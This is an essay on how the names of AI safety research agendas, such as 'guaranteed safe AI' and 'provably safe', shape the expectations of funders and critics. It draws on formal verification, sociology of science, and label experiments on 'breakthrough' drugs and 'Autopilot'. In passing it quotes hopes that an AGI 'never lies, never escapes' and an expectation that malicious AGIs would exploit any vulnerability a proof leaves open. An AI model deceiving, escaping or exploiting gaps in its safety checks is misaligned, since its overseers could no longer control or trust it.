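# How the names of AI safety research agendas shape expectations and criticism

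## What the words in agenda names claim

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, though researchers disagree about whether it covers all harms or mainly catastrophic ones. Much of the work belongs to research agendas, each with a stated goal, a preferred method and usually a name. Several names include words of assurance, such as "provably safe", "guaranteed safe", "verified" and "aligned". Each term has a fairly narrow meaning for the researchers who chose it and a looser one in ordinary English, and a funder, legislator or critic may see the name long before the definition. It is an open question how much the name alone changes what these readers expect, and much of the best evidence comes from outside AI.

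*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches with three parts: a world model (a mathematical description of the system's surroundings), a safety specification (a precise statement of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which uses the world model to check the system against the specification. One proposed use is screening orders for synthetic DNA. The specification would require the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin, and the world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. For each sequence, the AI would check that the risk of a harmful application stays below a conservative limit.

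Suppose a laboratory director receives two proposals for this screening system, identical except for their titles. One is called "guaranteed safe AI" and the other "AI with conditional quantitative safety bounds". Both titles fit the plan, but the first might well lead the director to expect that no dangerous sequence will ever get through. The second prompts questions about what is bounded, how large the bound is, and under which conditions it holds. The director should ask the same questions about the first proposal.

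The second title is invented but plausible. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of the 2024 paper, had already used both vocabularies in one sentence. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) proposed outlawing artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work) unless it has provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds.

### Five words with two meanings each

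ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) describes a gap between what specialists and the public mean by "safe". The guide, from two international standards bodies for people who draft product standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as whatever level society currently accepts. It says the public often takes "safe" to mean protection from all hazards, and calls this a misunderstanding. It advises against using the adjective where it adds no information, and recommends stating the objective instead, as in a "slip resistant" floor covering rather than a "safe" one. This is a committee's judgement about products, not research programmes, and the guide cites no survey to support it. Applying the same rule to "guaranteed safe AI" would still produce something close to the duller of the director's two titles.

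"Provable" has a weak and a strong sense. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) defines a provably compliant system as hardware, software or a social arrangement that provably meets certain formal specifications. In the talk, Tegmark set aside the weak sense of persuading a judge and claimed a much stronger one, in which the laws of physics make the harm impossible. This goes further than the paper's definition, because meeting a formal specification makes harm impossible only if the specification rules out that harm and the physical description is right.

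Specialists sometimes use "verified" for less than proof. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) ask for "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness" against mathematically stated requirements. They also extend the term "formal verification" to simulation methods that make a best-effort search for violations, though failing to find a violation doesn't prove that none exists. "Guaranteed" also has a broad meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a formal proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that would converge on the right bound given enough computation, although few people outside the field would call the last of these a guarantee.

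"Aligned" is a less mathematical term. In the narrow sense, an aligned system tries to do what its developer or user intends. Tegmark and Omohundro describe alignment work as fine-tuning neural networks to make their behaviour more aligned with human preferences, which makes alignment a matter of degree. "Safe" also appears without a qualifier, as in *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works.

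| Word | Technical meaning | Everyday meaning | An agenda that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable | A deduction from stated premises shows that the system meets a formal specification | Anyone can show it to be true beyond argument | Provably safe systems (Tegmark and Omohundro) |
| Guaranteed | A quantitative assurance holds relative to a world model | It will happen, and someone answers for it if it does not | Guaranteed safe AI (Dalrymple and colleagues) |
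| Verified | There is strong evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets mathematically stated requirements | Somebody has checked, and it is true | Verified AI (Seshia and colleagues) |
| Aligned | The system tries to do what its developer or user intends | It shares our values and is on our side | AI alignment |
| Safe | Free from risk that society does not tolerate | Nothing bad will happen | Safe world models (Yu) |

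Only the everyday sense of "safe" comes from a published source. The other four are ordinary usage, not survey results. The technical sense of "safe" in the table comes from product standards, and AI researchers do not use it consistently. Dalrymple and colleagues note that they use "safety" for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, a broader sense than the strict one in formal methods, the branch of computer science that specifies and proves properties of systems.

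### What a proof about a system establishes

Three of the five words depend on the idea of a mathematical proof about a machine. Seshia and colleagues describe the standard procedure. A verification tool takes a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E), and the property to check, called the specification (Φ). It returns "yes" if S satisfies Φ in E and "no" if it doesn't. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates Φ. Some tools attach a proof certificate to a "yes".

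The proof therefore gives a conditional guarantee that Φ holds if the machine behaves as S describes and its surroundings behave as E describes. It does not establish whether S, E and Φ accurately describe the real machine, the real surroundings and what people want, respectively.

Sometimes the "if" hardly weakens the claim. Tegmark described a toy experiment in which a small neural network learned to add binary numbers. An automated tool extracted the learned method as Python code, and the team then used Dafny, a programming language built for verification, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. The specification ("the output is the sum") covers everything a user could want, and the proof assumes almost nothing about the outside world.

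For a self-driving car, however, E is hard to specify. Seshia and colleagues point out that the property is easy to write down (keep a minimum distance from every object while moving), but in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. A modeller can allow the other road users any behaviour at all, but then the tool is likely to return so many spurious failures that its results are useless. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) likewise contrasts traditional software, which engineers judge against a fixed and known machine model, with AI systems, which operate in surroundings that their designers know only partly. The agenda names take the vocabulary of verification from settings where E was mostly known and apply it to systems for which specifying E is most of the problem.

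Advocates rightly stress that proofs are easy to check. Tegmark mentions a proof checker of 350 lines of Python, which a person can read in full even when the proof itself is too long for anyone to read. This is a good reason to trust the deduction, but it gives no reason to trust E.

The cost of a doubtful model is easy to work out. Suppose a proof bounds the chance of harm at one in a million, given the model, and the model has a 1% chance of being wrong. The rule is:

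P(harm) ≤ P(harm given a correct model) + P(model wrong)

The rule above follows from an identity that *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applied to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. If X is the catastrophe and A is "the argument is sound", then P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A). No probability exceeds one, so replacing P(A) and P(X | not A) with one can only raise the right-hand side, which gives the rule. Here the sum is 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, or about 1%, which is ten thousand times the figure in the proof. Making the proof a thousand times stronger would barely change the total, while halving the doubt about the model would nearly halve it.

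The 1% is an upper bound, and the true chance of harm may be far lower. If a wrong model led to harm only one time in a thousand, the chance of harm would be about 11 in a million. Which figure is closer depends on who is looking for flaws in the model. Tegmark and Omohundro expect malicious AGIs to find and exploit any vulnerabilities that a proof has not excluded. If they are right, a wrong model would very likely lead to harm, and the true chance would be close to 1%.

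The proof still has value. Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three parts (an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations) and suggest that an error rate of one in a thousand per simple calculation is not unreasonable. A machine-checked proof removes nearly all doubt about the third part, but doubts about the theory and the model remain. Yu lists many places where a world model can go wrong, including observations, memory, predicted dynamics and feedback. The calculation also assumes that the specification captures harm, so any doubt about that is another term to add.

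Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the point in a footnote that gives a version of the bound over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. With ε at one in ten thousand, that lower bound is about 99% over 100 steps and about 37% over 10,000. They suggest short deployments with fresh verification between them, and monitors for signs that the model is inaccurate. A later defence of the agenda, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, adds that a model can be vague and still true. For example, a model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees has less room for error than one that predicts the exact temperature. These measures all shrink the second term of the sum but don't bring it to zero.

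### Aims and achieved properties

"Alignment" names a goal that researchers are working toward. If a model misbehaves, its developers have made too little progress, but the name still fits their field. "Guaranteed safe" describes a system that already has a property, and most people would take one serious accident as contradicting it. This is a stricter test because the claim covers every case, so its defenders have to rule out all failures.

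Under the conditional reading, the developers could correctly say after an accident that the world model was wrong and the guarantee therefore never applied. A formal methods researcher would accept that as an explanation of the failure, but it would sound like an excuse to almost anyone else.

The grammar of an agenda's name doesn't reliably show whether researchers mean a goal or an achieved property. "Verified AI" sounds like an achieved property, but Seshia and colleagues define it as a goal. The titles of the three papers on verified AI, guaranteed safe AI and safe world models all begin with "Towards", a hedge that is lost when people shorten the title to the name of an agenda. "Alignment" is an aim, while calling a model "aligned" is a claim about a particular product. Dalrymple and colleagues do mean an achieved property, since they define a guaranteed safe system as one that comes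 with a quantitative guarantee. But that property is conditional, and the words "guaranteed safe" leave out the condition.

### Label effects, and why they are hard to see

A label effect is the change in people's judgement caused by changing a label but not the content it describes. Measuring one takes an experiment in which a researcher gives two randomly chosen groups the same description under different names and compares their answers. For example, if 60% of laboratory directors who saw the name "guaranteed safe AI" expected zero failures, and 40% of those who saw "AI with conditional quantitative safety bounds" did, the label effect would be 20 percentage points.

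Outside an experiment, an agenda's name and content tend to change together, or the content changes while the name stays the same. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025), a talk with the same title as the one from 2023, centres on "vericoding", in which neural networks write formally verified code, with success rates of 82% in Dafny and 27% in Lean, both proof languages. The earlier talk also covered verified code, but an audience that liked the second talk could have been responding only to the results, not the title.

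Criticism is harder still to interpret, because a critic may accept a plan but dislike its name, reject the plan under any name, or reject a plan they have mainly imagined from the name. The comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* include clear examples of the first two. One commenter, who works on the agenda, called the name a misnomer because "guarantee" does not suggest one imperfect layer of protection among several. Another, whose objection would apply under any name, called the agenda "vaporware" and thought it laughable to claim that anyone could specify and verify non-trivial safety properties.

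The second commenter added that monitoring a system at run time would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of an unconditional guarantee but not of a conditional one, because the monitor is there to detect when the condition fails. The word "guarantee" may have led the commenter to picture a stronger claim than the agenda makes, or the commenter may have understood the claim and been mocking the choice of word.

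A dispute about failure rates has the same ambiguity. One critic wrote that advocates believe they can guarantee failure rates of 0%, and Agustin Martinez Suñe objected that the approach seeks a quantifiable bound on the probability of failure. The critic might have got the 0% figure from the word "guaranteed" or from the prose of Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of making sure that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

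The consequences of a name depend mostly on funders, policymakers and critics. Funders choose between proposals, and a name that raises expectations could attract money now but lead to disappointment later. Policymakers may copy a word from a name into a rule, giving it legal force. A ban on AGI without provable bounds, for example, would cover more systems than a ban on AGI without quantitative bounds. Policymakers may also read little more than a heading. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has a passage headed "Guaranteed safety by design", and the text beneath it describes systems that meet their specification, or meet it with a probability that researchers can guarantee. Critics shape what funders and policymakers hear about an agenda.

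There are five kinds of evidence on how these audiences respond. Theories of language and expectation suggest how a name could matter. Randomised experiments and polls come closest to measuring the effect of a label, although many are about drugs, cars or privacy rather than AI. Older disputes over "verified" programs, "provable security" and the vocabulary of safety engineering show what happened when specialists argued over similar words, but there is no comparison group to show what a different word would have done. Written reactions to AI agendas record objections in the critics' own terms, with the ambiguity just described. The records of funders and governments show which words they adopted, but much less often why.

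## Theories of how a name creates expectations

Four theories suggest how a name could change what people expect of a research agenda. Three come from the sociology of science, where researchers have studied how talk about a technology's future affects current funding and confidence. The fourth comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint about how his colleagues named their programs. None of the theories concerns AI safety agendas. One is about promises and another is about people's distance from a technology, rather than names, so applying those two to a phrase such as "guaranteed safe AI" requires a further inference.

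### Promises that turn into requirements

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) defines expectations as present-day representations of what a technology will be like and be able to do. People act on these expectations long before anyone can check them. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that promises matter especially before a technology has shown any practical value, when it still needs investment. Most AI safety agendas are at that stage.

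Van Lente (1993) claimed in *Promising technology* that promises turn into requirements. Researchers announce what a technology will do, and a sponsor who finds this plausible pays for the work. The sponsor then has to justify the expense, so the announced ability becomes a target in plans and contracts. The researchers have to deliver it, and their competitors feel they have to match it. If the researchers fall short, the sponsor is disappointed and may withdraw.

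The cycle can also end well. Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, mention membrane technology, where promises from the 1970s onwards created a space for dedicated research that gradually produced working applications.

An agenda's name could matter twice in this cycle, first as the shortest statement of the promise and later as the standard for judging the results. Suppose a government agency funds the DNA-screening project under the title "guaranteed safe AI". After three years, the team proves that at most one dangerous order in a thousand will get through if the world model is right. Because of the title, officials may have told a minister to expect no dangerous orders at all, so the result would look like a failure. Had the title been "AI with conditional quantitative safety bounds", the same result would be roughly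 what the team had offered. The theory predicts that a stronger name will attract more support at the start and lose more of it after the same shortfall.

The evidence for the last step, disappointment, is mixed. Nik Brown, a sociologist who studies biotechnology, wrote that scholars of science and technology seem to face constant cycles of hype and disappointment, but conceded that this picture might be exaggerated. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013) examined internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity and concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot". Failure sometimes does little to weaken the promise. Rip and Voß cite research by Kornelia Konrad on the "information superhighway", a slogan of the early 1990s that led government agencies and cities to invest in projects. When projects failed, the sponsors blamed particular circumstances and invested in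 more projects.

Backers of guaranteed safe AI could react to an accident in the same way, by blaming a faulty world model and funding a better one. This would be reasonable if the fault was limited to that model. It would also mean that a strong name had attracted support without the later setback the theory predicts.

### Umbrella terms

The promise in the word "guaranteed" is fairly specific. Rip and Voß describe names that instead attract support because people with different aims can all use them. In their account, an umbrella term covers a variety of research areas and connects them, as a whole, to something policymakers or the public care about.

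Scientists seeking funding present their work as what Rip and Voß call a "sales proposal", adjusting the content and especially the terminology to match what is already on the political agenda. Policymakers look for promising fields that they can link to a public interest. When a phrase suits both groups, programmes, research centres and journals form around it. As more people join, they argue about what is central, what is peripheral and what doesn't belong.

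"Ageing research" is a simple example. The older name "biogerontology" refers to a scientific discipline, while "ageing research" covers any work relevant to an ageing society. A biologist can therefore take it to mean support for cell biology, and a minister can take it to mean help with the cost of care. The UK research councils planned to invest £486 million in this area through a new interdisciplinary initiative. Rip and Voß do not claim that the name secured the money, and a country where 40% of people will soon be over 50 has other reasons to fund such work.

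This breadth can lead to fights over membership, and nanotechnology is their main example. Once the word had become a major funding category, mainstream scientists shut out Eric Drexler, whose vision of molecular manufacturing had helped make it famous. An umbrella term also gives scientists a protected space at first to follow their own interests, but sponsors later ask what the public is getting for its money. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* describes a further problem in two areas of nanotechnology. Open-ended promises influenced policy discussions, but the people who would have had to develop actual products hesitated to invest because nobody had spelled out the eventual demand.

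"AI safety" is the more obvious umbrella term in this field, since people use it for harms as different as biased decisions and human extinction. "Guaranteed safe AI" is also somewhat broad. Its definition admits some estimates as well as proofs, so researchers with quite different methods can join, while a regulator may see only the word "guaranteed". If the theory is right, this breadth should help the agenda find allies now and lead to arguments later about whether an estimate counts as a guarantee.

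Rip and Voß based their account on documents, earlier studies and their own experience. They worked in both of the fields they use as case studies, nanotechnology and sustainability research, and acknowledge that they benefited from this. Their involvement gave them a good view of how people used the terms, but they had no similar field with a duller name to compare with nanotechnology.

### The certainty trough

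In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had studied nuclear missile guidance systems, distinguishes three groups by their distance from a technology. The makers are fairly uncertain about it, because they have seen the failed tests and know which assumptions are doubtful. People who are committed to the technology but only use the makers' results are much more certain, so MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect that the people who know a technology best trust it most. Outsiders who distrust the institutions behind the technology, or who favour a rival one, are the most uncertain. A graph of uncertainty against distance therefore has a trough in the middle.

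"Uncertain" here means lacking confidence in the technology, so a critic who is sure that a system will fail belongs in the most uncertain group.

The theory explains people's confidence by their position relative to the makers and gives names no special role. But people who see only finished results depend on summaries, and an agenda's name is its shortest summary. This suggests that a word like "guaranteed" will influence backers most. Journalists also work at a distance from the makers. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* quotes a magazine that called the VIPER microprocessor "the mathematically perfect chip".

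Some invented numbers show how a researcher could separate the two effects. Suppose people estimate the chance that a certified DNA-screening system will run for ten years without letting a dangerous order through:

| Group | Title: "guaranteed safe AI" | Title: "AI with conditional quantitative safety bounds" |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on the agenda | 60% | 60% |
| Funders | 85% | 75% |
| Critics | 30% | 30% |

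Under the duller title, funders are still 15 points more confident than researchers, a gap that comes from their position. The label effect is the 10 points that the stronger title adds to the funders' estimate, while everyone else's estimate stays the same.

If real answers looked like this, the name would cause a different problem for each group. The funders would ask too few questions about the conditions of the guarantee and be the most surprised if it failed. The researchers would know the conditions well and might think they had stated them clearly enough. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, give their formula for an unreliable world model in a footnote, which a busy official could easily miss. The critics would attack the confident version of the claim they hear from backers, and the researchers would feel misrepresented because they never held it. Much of the resulting argument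 would be about a claim that neither the researchers nor the critics believe.

Lahsen found evidence against the certainty trough when she observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who work with them. The modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting the shortcomings of their own models. People who spend years on a model may come to trust it too much, and the same could happen with a safety agenda.

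Lahsen also found it difficult to separate producers of knowledge from users, because several different groups help to build a climate model. The same problem arises in AI safety. David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, also ran a funding programme on the same idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body. It isn't clear whether someone with both roles counts as a maker or a backer under the theory. Researchers testing it with a survey would have to decide this before looking at the answers.

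### Wishful mnemonics

McDermott's essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) objects to wishful mnemonics. A mnemonic is a name that reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for, and a wishful one names the code after an ability the programmer hopes it will have. Calling a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" doesn't make it understand anything, since the computer would run the same instructions under any name. But readers see the word and assume the ability, and the programmer is likely to be the first person misled. McDermott proposed calling the loop "G0034" instead, then seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it performs some part of understanding.

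Drew McDermott criticized names such as "General Problem Solver," which he thought had caused a lot of needless excitement. He proposed calling that early program the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the complaint in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), and extended it from the names of program parts to the names of the tests that researchers use to compare programs. Researchers had named several of these tests after broad abilities such as language understanding. When programs outscored people on them, news outlets ran headlines saying that computers could read better than humans, although the tests measured something much narrower. Mitchell thought this vocabulary misled the public and influenced how experts thought about their own systems.

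A wishful name can mislead even when the proof is correct. Suppose the engineers of the DNA-screening system use the name "harmless" for the formula that the verifier checks. The name doesn't affect the check, and the verifier proves only a conditional bound on the risk. If someone then writes that "the system is provably harmless", the word "harmless" comes from the engineers' choice of name, not from the mathematics.

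McDermott's objection applies less well to "guaranteed", because Dalrymple and colleagues reserve the name for approaches that provide a quantitative guarantee. "Safe" is closer to a wishful mnemonic, because it names an outcome in the world, while the proof covers only the part of that outcome that the specification captures.

Drew McDermott's proposal to give programs meaningless names like "G0034" also suggests a way to measure how much a name shapes expectations. Readers could be shown the same research agenda under either the name "guaranteed safe AI" or the name "G0034". Whatever they still expect of the agenda when it is called "G0034" must come from its content.

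McDermott and MacKenzie disagree about whether a hopeful name can fool the makers of a technology. McDermott thought that the makers fooled themselves first, but if MacKenzie's trough is real, they know the technology's faults too well to be fooled. Lahsen's study of climate modellers gives McDermott some support, though nobody has shown that the names of their models had anything to do with their confidence. McDermott himself offered examples and ridicule, but no measurements.

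### The case that names matter little

A sceptic can accept all of these stories and still deny that the names affected expectations. Researchers who intend to make strong claims choose strong names. People who then expect a lot from the agenda may be responding to the claims, in which case they would have expected just as much under another name. Funders also have reason to look past the name, since they have money at stake and can ask experts to read the full proposal.

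Names also lose their literal meaning with use. McDermott remarked that by 1976 "GPS", short for General Problem Solver, had become a colourless label for one puzzle-solving program, which nobody who knew it still expected to solve problems in general.

The sceptic can also point to sustainability research, where, according to Rip and Voß, "sustainability science", "global change research" and "earth system science" competed for years without a winner, and sponsors set up programmes and research centres in several countries anyway. Concern about the environment evidently attracted money under more than one name. Rip and Voß ask whether umbrella terms are only the latest fashion in science funding, and reply that a term may disappear but the organisations built around it will last. This is a good reason to think that the funding mattered, but it doesn't show that a different word would have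 attracted less.

The same field also provides evidence against the sceptic. Rip and Voß describe a grey zone in which researchers relabelled existing work as sustainability research purely to become eligible for funding. The new name did not follow from the content of the work, and the researchers clearly expected it to make a difference. But it may have done so only by meeting a formal requirement, without changing what any funder believed.

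A familiar name can still do harm. Rip and Voß argue that an established term has effects because its users have forgotten the disputes that went into it. "Guaranteed" could come to suggest as little as "GPS" does, or officials could repeat it without asking what it covers. The sceptical view is most convincing for specialists who read the whole proposal. It is much less convincing for a minister who reads only the title, or when someone has to make a decision before the name's connotations have faded.

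### Predictions and possible counter-evidence

| Account | Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise and requirement | A stronger name brings more support early on and costs more of it after the same shortfall | Agendas with similar content and results gain and lose support at the same rate, whatever their names |
| Umbrella terms | A broader name attracts backers with more varied aims, who later disagree about what belongs under it | A narrow name for the same work attracts an equally varied group, or a broad one leads to no more disputes |
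| Certainty trough | Funders and other backers are more confident than researchers or critics, and a stronger name affects the backers most | Researchers on an agenda are as confident in it as its funders, or the name affects all groups equally |
| Wishful mnemonics | Readers and researchers alike credit a system with the ability in its name, and expect less of it under a neutral name | A neutral name leaves the expectations of both groups unchanged |
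| Names matter little | Informed readers judge an agenda in the same way under any name once they have read the description | Specialists who have read the full description still judge it differently under different names |

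## Experiments on labels that promise assurance: drugs, cars and privacy

Several teams have tested the sceptic's claim that people look past a name once they have read the description, in experiments on labels for drugs, cars and privacy technology. None of the studies was about an AI safety agenda, but like "guaranteed" and "provable", the words studied have narrow official or technical meanings that most readers don't know.

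### "Breakthrough" drugs

In 2012 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to designate a drug a "breakthrough therapy" if it treats a serious condition and preliminary evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments. The designation brings a faster review. The FDA can therefore call a drug a breakthrough while the evidence is still preliminary, although in ordinary English the word describes an advance that has already happened.

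Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues tested the word "breakthrough" in *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015). They recruited 597 American adults online and randomly gave each one of five short descriptions of the same fictitious drug for advanced lung cancer. According to Reuters Health, the basic facts were that the drug shrank tumours in about half of patients, that the effect lasted seven months, and that side effects included diarrhoea, nausea and vomiting.

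One group read a version that gave the facts and explained that the drug met the FDA's criteria, but never used the word "breakthrough". A second group's version added "promising", a word with no official meaning that appears in about half of the FDA's press releases on these drugs. A third group's version added "breakthrough". AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* (2015) gives the results for these three groups:

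| Description | Rated the drug "very" or "completely" effective | Rated the evidence "strong" or "extremely strong" |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 11% | 43% |
| Facts plus "promising" | 23% | 59% |
| Facts plus "breakthrough" | 25% | 63% |

The "breakthrough" label therefore had an effect of 14 percentage points on perceived effectiveness and 20 on perceived strength of evidence. Each group had about 120 people, so the margin of error on these differences is roughly ten points, and the trial is better evidence that the effect exists than of its exact size.

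"Promising" raised the ratings almost as much as "breakthrough", although it is a much weaker word. If the same is true of AI agendas, replacing "guaranteed" with milder praise might achieve very little, and a neutral description would work better. Readers overestimated the drug even without these words, which made the overestimate larger. Over 40% of the facts-only group called the evidence strong, although it showed only that tumours had shrunk, not that patients lived longer.

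The facts-only group in the trial also knew that the drug met the criteria, so the word "breakthrough" gave the other readers almost no extra information about it, and "promising" gave them none. This weakens the argument that readers were right to raise their estimates because an official designation is itself evidence. Research on actual breakthrough drugs does give that argument some support. *Special FDA designations for drug development* cites one study of nine cancer drugs that found a high clinical benefit for designated drugs, and another of 58 new drugs that found no significant difference in how well patients responded.

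The trial shows that readers can form an inflated impression even when the writer has used a word exactly as the law defines it. The FDA told Live Science that it writes its press releases to be "factual and non-promotional", and that the wording is there only to inform people of the designation. That may well be the agency's intention. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI could likewise say that their name is meant only to inform, since they publish a definition with it.

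### How far an explanation corrects the impression

The last two groups read "breakthrough" together with an explanation. According to The Hospitalist's *Word choice affects public perception of drugs*, the fourth group's explanation said that the FDA had approved the drug because it shrank tumours, that nobody had yet established an improvement in survival or symptoms, and that continued approval "may be contingent" on further trials. The fifth group's version changed only "may be" to "is".

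Adding a two-sentence explanation reduced misunderstanding. Among people who read "breakthrough" alone, 31% wrongly believed that researchers had proved that the drug saves lives, according to Medical Xpress' *Word 'breakthrough' dramatically affects perceptions of a new drug's effectiveness* (2015). The share was 16% with the tentative explanation and 10% with the firmer one. The difference between the two explanations is small enough to be due to chance.

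This was an easy test for an explanation, because the text answered the question directly. People who still said that the drug saved lives had just read that no one had shown that it improved survival. A vaguer impression, such as that a drug is very good, may be harder to correct because no single sentence contradicts it. Krishnamurti claimed only that clear disclosures can reduce some of the mistaken judgements. Joseph Ross and Rita Redberg, two editors of the journal that published the trial, thought that Congress and the FDA should abandon the word.

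In the trial, the explanation was part of the same short text, but patients often have to rely on a doctor to pass it on. In *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, fewer than half of physicians reported telling patients when the FDA had approved a drug based on a surrogate marker, such as tumour size, that stands in for the outcome patients care about. At least a third did not consider this relevant. Yet *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* found that two thirds of breakthrough approvals between 2013 and 2023 relied on surrogate markers in their main trials.

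The conditions of an AI safety guarantee could get lost in the same way between a research paper and a minister's briefing. The trial gives some reason to think that a sentence about the conditions would help the minister, but only if everyone who passes the research on keeps that sentence.

### Doctors and pharmacists

Doctors have more reason than the public to know the legal definition of "breakthrough", since they prescribe the drugs. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2016) surveyed American internists and specialists, and 692 of the 1,148 they contacted replied. The Hospitalist's *Survey says docs don't know FDA requirements* reports that 52% wrongly thought the designation requires strong evidence such as randomised trials, while 45% knew that preliminary evidence is enough. Some 77% believed it means there is high-quality evidence that the drug works better than existing treatments.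 Only one in five said they were familiar with the designation.

Many of the doctors also misunderstood "FDA-approved", a much more common term. Of those who replied, 73% wrongly thought it means that a drug is as effective as the ones already approved. This suggests that people can encounter a term every day without learning its official meaning.

In the survey's best-known result, 94% of doctors preferred a hypothetical drug with the label to one without it. The descriptions of the two drugs differed in more than the label. Deak, in *What do doctors know about FDA drug approval standards*, quotes one as an "FDA-designated breakthrough drug", while the other was said to have shown early promise, but it "has not been shown to improve survival or disease-related symptoms". Thompson (2016), in *Doctors often overestimate promise of newly approved drugs*, nevertheless described the two drugs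 as identical and said that doctors chose solely on the basis of the designation.

The second description is in effect the definition of the first, so a doctor who knew the definition would have no reason to prefer either drug. But only the second mentions a serious drawback, and many people would avoid a drug with a stated drawback even if the alternative had a meaningless name. The 94% therefore reflects both the appeal of the label and aversion to the drawback, and it greatly overstates the effect of the label alone. Members of the public faced a very similar choice at the end of the 2015 trial, and 92% picked the "breakthrough" drug. The same people's ratings of a single drug, with the facts held constant, had differed by only 14 to 20 points.

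The choice is more useful as a model of competition. Suppose two teams apply to the same fund with equally good plans for screening DNA orders. One calls its plan "guaranteed safe AI", and the other writes that its safety bound holds only if the world model is correct. A reviewer who doesn't realise that the first team's guarantee has the same condition may well prefer the first plan. Researchers would then have a practical reason to keep the stronger title even if they thought the duller one was more accurate.

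Kesselheim's team also ran an experiment in which a computer randomly gave each doctor one of four mock press releases about a lung-cancer drug (Brennan, 2016, *Physicians Lack Understanding of What 'Breakthrough' Designation Means, Study Finds*). One gave only the facts, one added the word "breakthrough", one also mentioned the speed of the review, and one included a warning that the effect on survival was unknown. Herink, Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards*, write that physicians in a survey reacted to the word "breakthrough" as the public had.

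Herink and colleagues put the same questions to pharmacists, who did much better on the facts. About 67% knew that the designation needs only preliminary evidence, yet 88.5% chose the "breakthrough" drug over the one that came with the definition. More than half must therefore have known the rule and picked the "breakthrough" drug anyway. The study also found that 63% were fairly or very certain that a breakthrough drug is a major advance over existing treatments.

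This result counts against the sceptic's expectation that knowledge cancels the effect of a name. The evidence is weaker because the choice again set a label against an admitted drawback, and because only 9.6% of the invited pharmacists took part. The low response makes the percentages a poor guide to pharmacists in general, but many of those who answered knew the definition and still preferred the label. They may have known the definition well enough to answer a test question without applying it when they chose a drug.

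Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues (2022), in *Physician perceptions of the FDA's Breakthrough Therapy designation*, repeated three of Kesselheim's questions and concluded that physicians were still more likely than not to misunderstand the term. McDermott had remarked that "GPS" lost its literal meaning among people who knew the program. But after about ten years of official use, "breakthrough" had kept its everyday meaning even among many people who prescribe the drugs. This may be because doctors keep seeing the word applied to new drugs, while the people who used "GPS" all knew the one small program it referred to.

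### "Autopilot" and four other names

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers, conducted for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It covered "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed but need the driver to watch the road at all times. Each driver answered questions about two names, drawn at random from five on the market: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. The interviewers didn't mention the makers or explain what the systems could do.

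IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of drivers asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names. About 6% thought a nap would be acceptable with "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the others. The survey also covered reading, texting and talking on a phone. Teoh found that "Autopilot" had the highest share for every behaviour and that the other four names differed much less from one another.

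Random assignment makes it very likely that the name caused the gap of at least 15 points. But "Autopilot" was already famous as Tesla's system, and some drivers may have been thinking of news stories or videos about Tesla cars. The survey cannot separate the effect of the name's literal meaning from the effect of its reputation. A new name for an AI agenda would at first influence people only through its literal meaning.

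The names also misled people about the differences between the systems. According to IIHS, four of the five systems warned drivers who let go of the wheel. Super Cruise used a camera to check that the driver was looking ahead, so hands-off driving was easier to justify with it than with the others. Yet no more than a third of drivers thought hands-off driving was safe with it. Another study, *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, asked drivers to rate 13 terms by how much of the driving each seemed to say the vehicle would do, and in several cases the answers didn't match the technical definitions.

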